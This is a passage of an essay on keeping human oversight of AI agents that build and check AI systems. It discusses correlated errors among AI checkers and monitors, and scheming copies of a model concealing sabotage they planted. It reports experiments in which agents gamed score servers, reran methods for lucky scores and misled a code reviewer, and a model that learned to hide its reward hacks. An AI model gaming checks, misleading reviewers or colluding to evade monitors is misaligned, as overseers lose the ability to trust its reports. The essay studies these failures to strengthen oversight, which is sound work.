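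B can be slow, badly written or even malicious, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. A match shows only that A's machine code corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to check the source code for ordinary flaws.

AI developers can use only part of this remedy. A model has no source code to compare its weights with, and two companies training on the same data would get different weights even if neither did anything wrong. But the method would work fairly well for ordinary code in the development pipeline. A company could ask another developer's model to write a second version of its scoring code from the same description, run both versions on 10,000 attempts, and investigate every attempt where the scores differ. This would reveal any fault that affected those scores, unless both versions had the same fault or the description was wrong.

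### How much a second checker adds

The value of a second checker depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. If two checkers each miss a share p of faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss a fraction p of faults and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss a fault is p² + ρp(1 − p). The first term is the chance if their errors are independent, and the second is the extra chance due to correlation. If each checker misses 10% of faults, together they miss 1% when their errors are independent and 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. That correlation reduces the share of the first checker's misses that the second catches from 90% to 45%.

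Adding more checkers may not help. Suppose one fault in 19 is undetectable by any checker, and each checker independently misses 5% of the other faults. Each checker then misses 10% of all faults, and the correlation between any two checkers' misses is 0.5. Two checkers together miss 5.5% of faults, and a hundred still miss 5.3%, because no checker can detect the faults that remain.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think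 Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't a value of ρ. Answering exam questions is also rather different from looking for a bug in training code. But these results make it hard to assume that two leading models are independent just because rival companies made them.

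People who work separately also make some of the same mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write a program from the same specification, then ran all the versions on a million inputs. More than one version failed on 1,255 inputs, far more than if the failures had been independent. So AI checkers don't have to be perfectly independent to improve on human ones.

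To be independent, an AI checker should at least start from different weights than the model it checks, since subliminal learning mostly requires a shared starting point. It shouldn't have been trained on that model's output, because such training makes judges more lenient. It should read the code and raw logs, since a checker that reads only the agent's summary will miss whatever the agent left out.

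Deliberate sabotage is a harder case. The errors that two copies of a model make on ordinary bugs might have a low correlation because they are partly random. But if the model is scheming, the copy that reviews the code may share the aims of the copy that planted the flaw and let it through on purpose. The correlation could then be close to 1 for the most dangerous flaws, and a test on ordinary bugs would not reveal this.

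### AI reviewers at work

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the codebase before it can be merged. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents and missed the rest. The result is impressive because these bugs had already got past some very good engineers. But Anthropic credits the code in that analysis to its engineers, and Claude now writes most of the code it reviews. If Claude tends to overlook the same mistakes it tends to make, it could catch a smaller share of the bugs in new code.

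Anthropic also uses AI to monitor what its agents do. The monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts each week, or one or two of every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, and according to Pistillo and colleagues, they do so only after automated filtering and AI summarisation. AI alone therefore reviews nearly everything the agents do. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July 2026.

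Sometimes a model checks itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess the safety of each conversation it has just had, mainly to find users who want help with something harmful. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

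However, the 78% leaves out any conversation that both checkers missed. If their errors were independent, Claude would catch about 78% of all harmful conversations. If both checkers were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the same overlap would mean that each caught only 56%. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has published the actual correlation. To find out which figure is closer, Anthropic would need a sample of conversations that someone had judged by another method.

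Claude also helps to check Anthropic's judgement of Claude. The company's August 2026 risk report assesses how dangerous misalignment in its models might be, and includes Claude's review of that assessment. Publishing the review is useful because readers can check Claude's criticisms for themselves. Claude's approval is much weaker evidence, since a misaligned Claude would have reason to give it.

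### Claude's first attempt at alignment research

Two Anthropic experiments in which agents did alignment research show fairly clearly how much depends on who judges the results. The first, the April 2026 experiment, tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The weak model stood in for people, and the strong one for AI systems smarter than people. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, closed 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23%.

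A program on a separate server scored the agents' predictions against the correct answers, which the agents couldn't see, so the success didn't depend on Claude's opinion of its own work. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and some worked out the answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the weak model. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.

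None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones. The researchers had also prepared separate, harder test questions, a common way to expose such shortcuts. The shortcuts in mathematics and coding worked on those questions too, presumably because the questions contained the same patterns. People found the cheating by examining the agents' methods, and disqualified those entries.

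The honest methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method, developed on chat data, closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second-best closed 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse. Researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had closed 78% of the gap. They suspect they applied it poorly, so the result is weak evidence that such methods can't work at that scale.

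Wen and colleagues could still understand everything the agents proposed, and checking it took far less time than inventing it would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results. Research would then become "merely hill-climbing" without understanding, they write.

### Claude training other models to behave

In August 2026, Anthropic tried something closer to real alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and checked its scores on several public tests. The researchers kept another test hidden from the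 agents.

The agents improved the models on all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also worked on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, Anthropic reports an average of 85% across several runs, compared with 20% for proposals from experienced human researchers. The 28 researchers, who covered seven of the ten problems, each had up to eight hours to devise a method and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Each of the agents' figures was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues seem right not to treat this as a direct comparison.

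Claude did much of the judging. One copy of Opus 4.8 read each method's code and decided whether it followed the rules. In further tests using simulated conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user and graded the model's behaviour. Afterwards, Opus 4.8 searched the agents' transcripts for cheating and found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of them, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan.

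The 2.4% is a minimum because it counts only the cheating that Claude caught in Claude's work. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that Claude caught most of it, since Opus 4.8 still tends to mention misbehaviour in its written reasoning. That would change if training taught a later model to leave misbehaviour out of its reasoning, as an accidental penalty did in Google's experiment.

The judging was only partly circular. Other researchers had built the public tests, some of which used fixed scoring rules, and people had inspected about 25 questions and 25 answers from each test before using it. But the check for whether training had damaged the models' other abilities was rather loose. The models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. They still passed because each test had so few questions that only a drop of more than roughly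 11 to 13 points was certain to count as a failure.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 agents improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the agents closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. But this time the agents were optimising the score from simulated conversations, with no public tests, so part of the gain may come from learning what satisfies the judge. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

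Together, the experiments are good evidence that agents can reduce kinds of misbehaviour that people already know how to measure. They are much weaker evidence about failures that have no test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a test, the agents would have nothing to optimise.

### Weaker models that people can trust

One way to avoid relying on an AI checker that might itself scheme is to use a model too weak to do so. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research had GPT-4 write code and try to slip in back doors. GPT-3.5, a clearly less capable model, rated how suspicious each program was, and people examined a small number of the most suspicious ones. Procedures like this worked substantially better than simple alternatives, even though the weaker model did most of the checking.

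The two-checker formula helps explain how a worse checker can be more useful. Suppose a strong reviewer misses 10% of faults. Adding an equally strong reviewer whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's leaves 5.5% of faults undetected, while adding a weak one that misses 30% independently leaves 3%.

However, a weak model's errors may not stay independent of the strong reviewer's. The weak model will mostly miss faults in difficult work it can't follow, which is where a clever saboteur would put the flaw, and the strong reviewer is likely to struggle with the same work. The problem gets worse as the gap between the two models grows. Zhang and colleagues also found that self-assessment improves as models become more capable, which is a reason to prefer strong checkers. A company should probably use both weak and strong checkers.

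### Letting models argue

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a different approach in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, because the opponent only has to point out one false step. A person who couldn't review a thousand lines of training code might well be able to judge an argument about one of them.

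Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. However, the stories contained the correct answers, and debaters could quote passages that the judges knew were genuine. In AI research, the correct answer may not be written down anywhere.

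Debate also depends on at least one debater that detects the fault and is inclined to reveal it. Two copies of a model may both miss the fault, and two scheming copies might both conceal it. Using models from different developers would help against concealment, and would help catch missed faults to the extent that the models' errors differ.

### Testing explanations by what they predict

People can also test an AI explanation without asking another AI system to judge it. Anthropic reports that after a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the problem to a single obscure debugging setting, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix in about two hours. An engineer who didn't know why the setting mattered could still turn it on and off and see whether the jobs crashed.

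An explanation has to be tested with predictions that would probably fail if it were wrong. If a wrong explanation would pass each test half the time, ten independent passes make that explanation about a thousand times less likely relative to the right one. Ten passes hardly change anything if it would pass each test 99% of the time. The agent that wrote the explanation shouldn't choose the tests, because it could pick ones that the explanation would pass even if it were wrong.

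Testing predictions matters because a convincing explanation may be wrong. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measured how well people could use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to related questions. For example, if a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanations often led to wrong predictions, and those that sounded more plausible did not lead to more accurate ones. The models tested are now old, but a reader still can't tell how accurate an explanation is just from how good it sounds.

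Running the system is probably the best way to check an AI tool's claims about bugs and experimental results without having to trust another AI tool. It works less well for claims about what a model would do in a situation that nobody can safely create, such as a real opportunity to escape control.

### What people should spend their time reading

According to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), even non-technical employees at the company would need half their working week to read all the output of their Claude agents. If people read only the output that AI monitors flag, they can find the monitors' false alarms but not the problems the monitors miss.

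Human reviewers could learn more by reading a small random sample of the work that every AI checker has passed. If they found no faults in 300 pieces, the 3/n rule would suggest that fewer than 1% of all the passed work contains a fault they would recognise. They wouldn't need to know how correlated the checkers are, because the sample directly measures what all the checkers missed. It can't rule out rare sabotage, though.

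The reviewer's judgement also has to be independent of the AI's. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. A reviewer who learned how the code works from Claude's explanations may make the same mistakes as Claude, and would then add little as a second checker. To avoid this, a company would need some people who know the system well enough to examine the code and raw logs themselves, and who do so before reading any AI summary.

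## Understanding spread across many people

People who check code and raw logs will each know only part of the development pipeline. That was already true before agents wrote any of it, and it is true of most complicated things people make. Nobody understands every part of an airliner or a computer chip, yet airliners are very safe, which suggests that it isn't dangerous in itself for no individual to understand the whole. This objection to concerns about lost understanding has some force, because most of the testimony from AI companies comes from individuals describing how little they personally follow.

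### Knowing through other people

The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that people can have good reason to believe something without having any of the evidence for it, if they have good reason to believe that someone else does. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched millions of pictures for 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own paper. None of them was a theorist, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it.

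In a simplified version of Hardwig's example, A has evidence for one claim and B has evidence for another. C relies on A's claim to draw a conclusion, D combines that conclusion with B's claim, and E relies on D. Hardwig says that either E knows the final result without having the evidence, or only the group knows it. In both cases, the chain must end with people who have the evidence. If A had only assumed that somebody else checked the first claim, the result would be unsupported, but E would be just as confident in it.

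Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, studied this kind of dependence on the bridge of a US Navy ship. Near land, some of the crew sight landmarks and report their bearings, and others record the bearings and draw them as lines on a chart, which cross at the ship's position. Hutchins treats the whole team, rather than any one sailor, as doing the thinking. How well the team thinks depends on its organisation as well as its members. In Hutchins's computer simulations, more communication didn't always help, because members who share their opinions too early can all settle on the same wrong interpretation.

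The sailors' knowledge also overlaps. Someone who now plots the lines has usually taken bearings before, so they can recognise a bearing that makes no sense. If agents took over the junior jobs at an AI company, its senior staff would eventually be people who had never done those jobs.

### A proof that nobody had read

The classification of finite simple groups tested how widely mathematicians could spread the understanding of a single proof. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. The theorem says that every finite simple group either belongs to one of a few known families or is one of 26 exceptions. According to *A Group Theory of Group Theory* (Steingart, 2012), more than 100 mathematicians worked on the proof over 30 years and published it in hundreds of articles.

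Habgood-Coote and Tanswell report in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* that nobody managed the project centrally and nobody has read the whole proof. A mathematician who reviewed one 260-page paper admitted in print to not having read or followed all the details. Colleagues accepted such papers partly because they trusted the people who wrote them.

Daniel Gorenstein, who came closest to leading the project, announced that mathematicians had completed the proof in February 1981. But nobody had finished one large case, the quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed this gap in 2004, in two volumes of more than 1,200 pages. By then, mathematicians had been using the theorem for over 20 years to solve most of the major problems in their field.

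The gap turned out not to hide any missing groups. But when somebody asked John Thompson, a leading contributor, whether he would ever find a group the proof had missed, he answered, "Absolutely not. No chance."

Another serious fault survived until 2026. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to translate the proof into Lean, which took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published proof. Huxiu's Chinese news report *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) says the most important was a false step in an argument from 1986. Axiom repaired it with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, using a theory Solomon had developed in 1976.

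Lyons and Solomon had worked on the classification for decades and could still help. In 2015, Smith worried about how long that would last: "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget."

The classification partly supports the objection, because people who each understood a fraction of the proof arrived at the right list. But in both serious failures, mathematicians relied on a part that nobody had correctly proved.

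### Ten parts and five people

"No one understands everything" is easy to confuse with "there is a part that no one understands". If U(x, p) means that person x understands part p, the two claims are:

No one understands everything: ∀x ∃p ¬U(x, p)

There is a part that no one understands: ∃p ∀x ¬U(x, p)

When understanding is spread across many people, each person lacks some part, but different people can lack different parts. Airliners show that this can be safe, but they are very little evidence about cases where everyone lacks the same part.

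Suppose a system has ten parts in a row, and each passes its output to the next. Five people each understand two neighbouring parts, the link between them and the link to the next part. Nobody understands more than a fifth of the parts, but if any part or link fails, there is someone to ask who understands it.

Agents then rewrite parts seven and eight and the link between them, and the person responsible stops reading the code. The average number of parts each person understands falls only from 2 to 1.6, and four of the five people notice no change in their own work. But if part seven fails, nobody can explain why. The links to parts six and nine are also less well understood. For example, the person who knows part six can say what it sends to part seven, but not what part seven does with it.

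A fault can also lie entirely in the link between two parts. Suppose part seven records a model's attempts at a task, and part eight penalises shortcuts. Both could work as intended while part seven passes on the model's private reasoning along with its answer. Google's accidental penalty was a mistake of this kind.

When people build something, at least one person understands each part at first, because they built it. The comparison with airliners relies on this assumption. To design three times as many parts, an aircraft maker has to hire more engineers, who will then know those parts. An AI company can run more agents instead. If five people can each keep up with two parts and the agents expand the system to 30, at least 20 parts have nobody who understands them.

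Human organisations also lose track of parts of the systems they use. Many companies run old software whose programmers left years ago. They often cope by changing it as little as possible, but AI developers can hardly do that with a pipeline they are constantly rebuilding.

### Keeping every part covered

For shared understanding to work, each part needs a person who can answer questions about it. Bodkin and colleagues propose oral examinations that apply this standard to a team. They would give the team about two months to restore understanding of an important system after an expert leaves.

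Such losses are less likely when people's knowledge overlaps. Suppose each of the five people has a 20% chance of leaving within a year, independently of the others. If each part has only one expert, the chance that every part still has one at the end of the year is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each person also learns the next person's two parts, with the fifth learning the first person's, a part loses its last expert only if both people who know it leave. The chance that every part still has an expert then rises to about 84%. This requires everyone to learn twice as much, and it helps less if everyone's understanding fades at the same time because agents have taken over their work.

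Somebody also has to understand how the parts connect. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the papers behind the classification used different definitions and notation. A team that used AI to check some of the proof had to resolve a conflict between the definitions in two classic texts. Conflicts like this are easy to miss because an expert could check either text alone and find nothing wrong.

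Finally, questions and warnings have to reach the right person, as OpenAI's early signs of the Hugging Face attack did not.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

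People at Boeing knew a good deal about the danger of MCAS. One of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to it in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that the aircraft's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Airline pilots didn't know about the system because Boeing had removed references to it from their materials.

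The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, also knew too little. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of international regulators, found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete system. According to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, Boeing's description of MCAS lacked full details of when it activated and how far it could push the nose down. An FAA engineer could have read that description carefully and still missed the danger.

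Ignorance was only part of the problem. Boeing also dismissed or inadequately addressed concerns that its own staff had raised about MCAS, according to AirInsight's (2020) summary of the House report. A company under pressure to deliver may ignore a warning even from someone who understands the system well.

The MAX is evidence against relying too confidently on shared understanding, which failed even in a mature industry with a specialised regulator. But because the knowledge existed, people could piece it together afterwards. House investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records and interviewed the people responsible. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could activate. If AI agents alone had understood MCAS, no engineer could have warned of the danger beforehand, and the investigators would have had to start by working out what the software did.

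### Whether agents can belong to the group

Perhaps someone does understand parts seven and eight, if the agents count. Hardwig defines an expert by sustained inquiry into a subject, and an agent may have studied a piece of code more thoroughly than any person and can answer questions about it at any hour. Excluding it merely because it isn't human would be odd.

But Hardwig also requires the non-expert to have good reason to believe that the expert has the evidence. Non-experts can reasonably refuse to defer to someone who may be lying, protecting colleagues or hiding a mistake. Such faults matter less among experts, who can test each other's arguments. If only AI agents understand a part of AI development, only other agents can test their arguments, and those agents may have the same weights and aims.

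To count as a member of the group, an agent would therefore need a record of correct answers about its part, checked against answers people had established independently. It would also have to report problems without being asked. The model in Google's experiment, which learned not to mention its reward hacks, would not qualify.

People must also be able to question the agent later. An engineer can often explain, months after writing some code, why they rejected the alternative. Once an agent has finished its task, a new copy may have only the code and whatever notes the first copy left. The new copy can work out what the code does, but it may give a plausible but unfounded reason for a choice that neither the code nor the notes explain. A company would have to preserve the agent's records, and probably the model too, and arrange a handover before retiring either.

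For most purposes, a thousand copies of an AI model are closer to one expert than to a thousand experts. The copies share the same blind spots and can all disappear in the same upgrade, whereas two people will usually leave at different times.

Axiom's agents came fairly close to meeting these conditions. Lean checked their logic, and mathematicians who knew the subject helped with the most serious fault. There is no such checker for an agent's explanation of why a reward signal will produce an honest model.

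A company could reasonably let agents be the only ones who understand some routine code, if people can test it and a failure would do limited harm. It shouldn't do this with rewards, evaluations or monitors. If agents had tampered with one of those, the company would have to ask the same agents, or closely related models, what had gone wrong.

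## What delegation in human organisations shows

Managers have long directed people whose work they couldn't do or judge. A health minister approves a vaccination programme without being able to check the immunology, and patients let surgeons operate on them after a short conversation. This usually goes well. Perhaps people could direct AI agents that do research in the same way, by setting goals for work they don't understand and judging the agents by the results.

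### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the person who hands over a task the principal and the one who does it the agent, or delegate. The principal can't see everything the delegate knows or does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) separates hidden information from hidden action. A patient can't observe a surgeon's skill before agreeing to an operation (hidden information), or how carefully the surgeon works once the patient is asleep (hidden action).

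Delegates can cause trouble even if they want exactly what the principal wants. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a gap in information can be enough to make a well-meaning delegate do something the principal would have rejected. So the problem would remain even if, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests, most present AI agents have no hidden agenda.

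Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of delegating into three parts in 1976, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their scheme to AI:

cost of delegating = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends on checking the delegate's work. Bonding is the cost of commitments that restrict the delegate, such as limits built into an AI agent. Residual loss is the harm from bad decisions that monitoring and bonding fail to prevent. Giving the delegate more authority reduces monitoring but raises the residual loss.

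AI companies have a strong incentive to make that trade. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. That delay affects the company every day, but the residual loss may not appear for years, and in a catastrophe most of it would fall on people outside the company.

### Checking the work from outside

Someone who can't judge the work can often judge the result, as when a patient can tell whether their knee still hurts after treatment. This works best when results arrive quickly and the delegate can't fake them. Tests can check a coding agent's work within minutes, but agents also exploit the measures used to judge them. An agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them unresolved. Some results have no good measure. A minister may not find out whether an economic adviser was right until after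 the next election, and a company may never find out that its agents could have done better safety research.

Rival experts can help someone who delegates work but can't measure the result. A patient gains from a second opinion because the second doctor trained elsewhere and is willing to contradict the first. Asking another copy of the same model is more like asking the first doctor again. A competitor's model is a better choice, although leading models share many errors. Patients are also protected by the thousands of other surgeons who could recognise bad surgery. Humans would have no such protection in any part of AI development where AI agents became the only experts.

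Auditors don't need to be able to do the job they audit. They compare the delegate's records with records the delegate couldn't have written, such as bank statements. An AI company could do this without understanding the research. If an agent ran 40 experiments and reported only the best 12, the computing cluster's own records would show the other 28. A program could make this comparison as fast as the agents work. The comparison wouldn't reveal that an experiment was badly designed, because that takes an expert's judgement. People already read only a tiny share of what agents do, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats how many agents one expert can reliably oversee as an open question.

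### Giving the delegate something to lose

Professional standing, legal liability and the threat of dismissal can influence delegates before anyone checks their work. Suppose cheating would gain a delegate G, the chance of discovery is p, and discovery would cost the delegate L. A delegate who weighs only these won't cheat if:

p × L > G

Nick Leeson, the trader who brought down Barings Bank, stood to receive a bonus of £450,000 for 1994. With a 10% chance of being caught, cheating for that bonus would make no sense if he valued what he would lose, including his career and freedom, at more than £4.5 million.

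For an AI agent, L may be close to zero. If so, a better monitor will catch more cheating but won't deter any. Developers can penalise cheating in training, which changes what later versions tend to do, but the penalty may teach those versions to hide their cheating, as Google's accidental penalty did.

A surgeon has a reputation to protect, but a model has no career, and a successor will replace it within months however well it behaves. Reputation also helps people judge whom to trust with a task, and here AI agents have an advantage. Thousands of copies of a model share the same weights, so the record of some copies is evidence about all of them, at least until the next model arrives, while one surgeon's record is little evidence about the next surgeon.

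Nobody can sue or imprison an AI agent, but courts can hold its developer liable, which gives the developer a reason to supervise it. However, a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of owing ten times its assets is hardly worse than the threat of losing them all. Liability is therefore weakest as a deterrent to catastrophes.

Dismissing an AI agent is easier than dismissing a person, as long as the company still controls the agent. But the company also needs a replacement. A hospital can hire another surgeon, but a company whose staff no longer know the code might have to choose between another version of the same model and a competitor's. Practising the handover would help. Many banks make traders take two consecutive weeks of leave, so that a colleague has to manage their positions and may discover anything they have hidden. AI companies could regularly hand a project to another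 developer's model, with the raw files but without the first model's summaries.

### Barings and its star trader

Barings was a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. Leeson, its head trader in Singapore, had permission to do arbitrage, which means buying something on one exchange and selling it on another where the price is slightly higher. This involves little risk and normally earns little. Instead, he was betting huge sums on Japanese share and bond prices, and losing. According to the Chancellor of the Exchequer's summary of the official inquiry, given in Parliament (Hansard, 1995), Leeson's hidden losses exceeded £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and had reached £827 million when the bank collapsed in February 1995.

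At one point, Barings's managers believed that Nick Leeson's arbitrage produced over 60% of the revenue from the bank's worldwide derivatives business, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). *Barings brought down by old-style approach* (Davis, 1995) reported that the chairman found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". Anyone who understood arbitrage should have found them alarming, because competitors would normally rush into such a profitable riskless trade until the profit disappeared.

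Official investigators disagreed about how much this ignorance mattered. According to the South China Morning Post's *Barings management blamed for collapse*, the failings that inspectors in Singapore blamed included "a general lack of understanding of the futures business" among senior executives. The British inquiry concluded that the business wasn't especially complex and that people had failed to do their jobs. Leeson could falsify the paperwork for his own trades because he also ran the back office that processed it. Internal auditors recommended in 1994 that he give up running the back office, but managers didn't act. The external auditor in Singapore judged the controls satisfactory.

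Barings also sent Leeson money without checking what it was for. On paper, the bank was lending clients more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral. A manager could have questioned this lending without knowing what a futures contract is. But managers had a reason not to ask, because Barings paid out half its profits as bonuses. By Davis's figures, Leeson's losses would have cut the 1994 profit before bonuses and tax from £204.8 million to £19.8 million.

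Basic controls would probably have exposed Leeson even if his managers had still not understood his business. Their ignorance mattered because it led them to mistake warning signs for signs of success. They expected a successful arbitrage business to produce large profits, large trades and large demands for cash.

AI developers could easily make the same mistake, because they hardly know what a normal result looks like. When Anthropic's agents far outscored human researchers in the experiment on weak supervisors, they might have found a better method or a loophole, and it turned out to be both. Agents also increasingly help both to build models and to test them, which is like doing both the trading and the paperwork. Splitting those jobs between copies of one model would separate them only weakly.

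### How bad mortgages became triple-A

Before 2008, investors around the world bought securities backed by American mortgages because rating agencies had graded them triple-A, the safest grade. Banks pooled mortgages and sold slices of each pool, with the bottom slices taking the first losses. They then pooled the lower slices from many of these securities into a new one, called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and the agencies rated most of it triple-A. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, they did so because they believed that if one of the underlying securities went bad, another was very unlikely to go bad at the same time.

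The ratings were extremely sensitive to that belief. As a simplified example, suppose the top slice loses money only if five securities all fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. The chance of a loss is 1 in 100,000 if the securities fail independently, but 1 in 10 if they always fail together.

Moody's, one of the three big credit rating agencies, had no good data on how closely defaults on different mortgage-backed securities were related. Gary Witt, a former manager there, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Moody's asked its analysts for their opinions. He said of the resulting correlation estimates that the agency "made them up". When Moody's rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) built from these securities, it relied on its earlier ratings of the securities without looking at the mortgages inside them, so any mistake in those ratings carried over to the CDOs.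 An AI company takes a similar risk if a model evaluates its successor using tests and training data that the same family of models produced.

House prices fell across the country, and the securities failed together. *Credit Rating Agencies In the Crosshairs* (Mayer, 2010) reports that in 2008 Standard & Poor's downgraded almost half of the nearly 10,000 CDOs it had rated. It quotes James Cayne, former head of the investment bank Bear Stearns, as saying that "none of us was equipped" to compare one bank's AA-rated securities with another's. So the buyers depended on raters who didn't understand the product well either.

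The raters also had reasons not to look harder. The banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency, so competition rewarded leniency. The rival agencies used similar methods. Moody's had too few staff, and many left to work for the banks. The US financial regulator, the SEC (2008), examined the three agencies and found that none had comprehensive written procedures for rating these products. Investors who sued mostly failed, because courts treated ratings as opinions. In the *Statement of Richard Michalek*, the former Moody's analyst told the US Senate that the failures were unsurprising given the incentives on competent, rational people.

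Incomprehension probably contributed more here than at Barings. Even an honest agency with plenty of staff would have had little data on how such mortgages behave when prices fall everywhere. But incentives helped to keep the agencies ignorant. Witt got approval to check a few CDOs against the securities beneath them, then couldn't buy the software because of a contract dispute, while Moody's went on rating new deals. An agency with more to lose from a wrong rating might have waited for the answer. (The Commission called the whole crisis avoidable, although Rusch, in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*, notes that four members dissented.)

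The case also suggests that rival experts are a less dependable safeguard, because they protect the people who rely on a verdict only if those people choose the expert. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluators could end up with lenient ones, whether they are people or models.

### Where AI agents are easier to supervise

The British inquiry never established Leeson's motives or whether he acted alone. He declined to cooperate, and legal obstacles kept some documents in Singapore. An AI company can keep a complete log of everything its agents read, wrote and ran, and can search it without their permission. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a principal sees an AI agent only through such traces and has no direct access to its internal state. The same is true of human delegates, but interpretability tools already give a partial view inside a model, which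 no employer has of an employee.

A company may have the records and not use them. Chan and colleagues distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight a company achieves, which may be much less because of cost or negligence. Barings had information in London about the account where Leeson hid his losses, but nobody analysed it.

Companies can also repeat a test on an AI agent as often as they like, whereas no bank could put a trader in the same tempting position 1,000 times. A developer could let an agent edit the record of its own results in half of 1,000 otherwise identical runs, and see whether the reported results are better in those runs. This is much better evidence than an interview or a reference, provided that the agent doesn't recognise the test.

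Investigators question suspects separately because people who haven't agreed on a story tend to contradict each other. A company can do the same with copies of an agent. If it asks ten copies why the agent chose a particular reward and gets six different reasons, most of them are probably guesses. Agreement is less informative because copies with the same weights may invent the same false explanation without communicating, which two human suspects are unlikely to do.

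### How much the comparison proves

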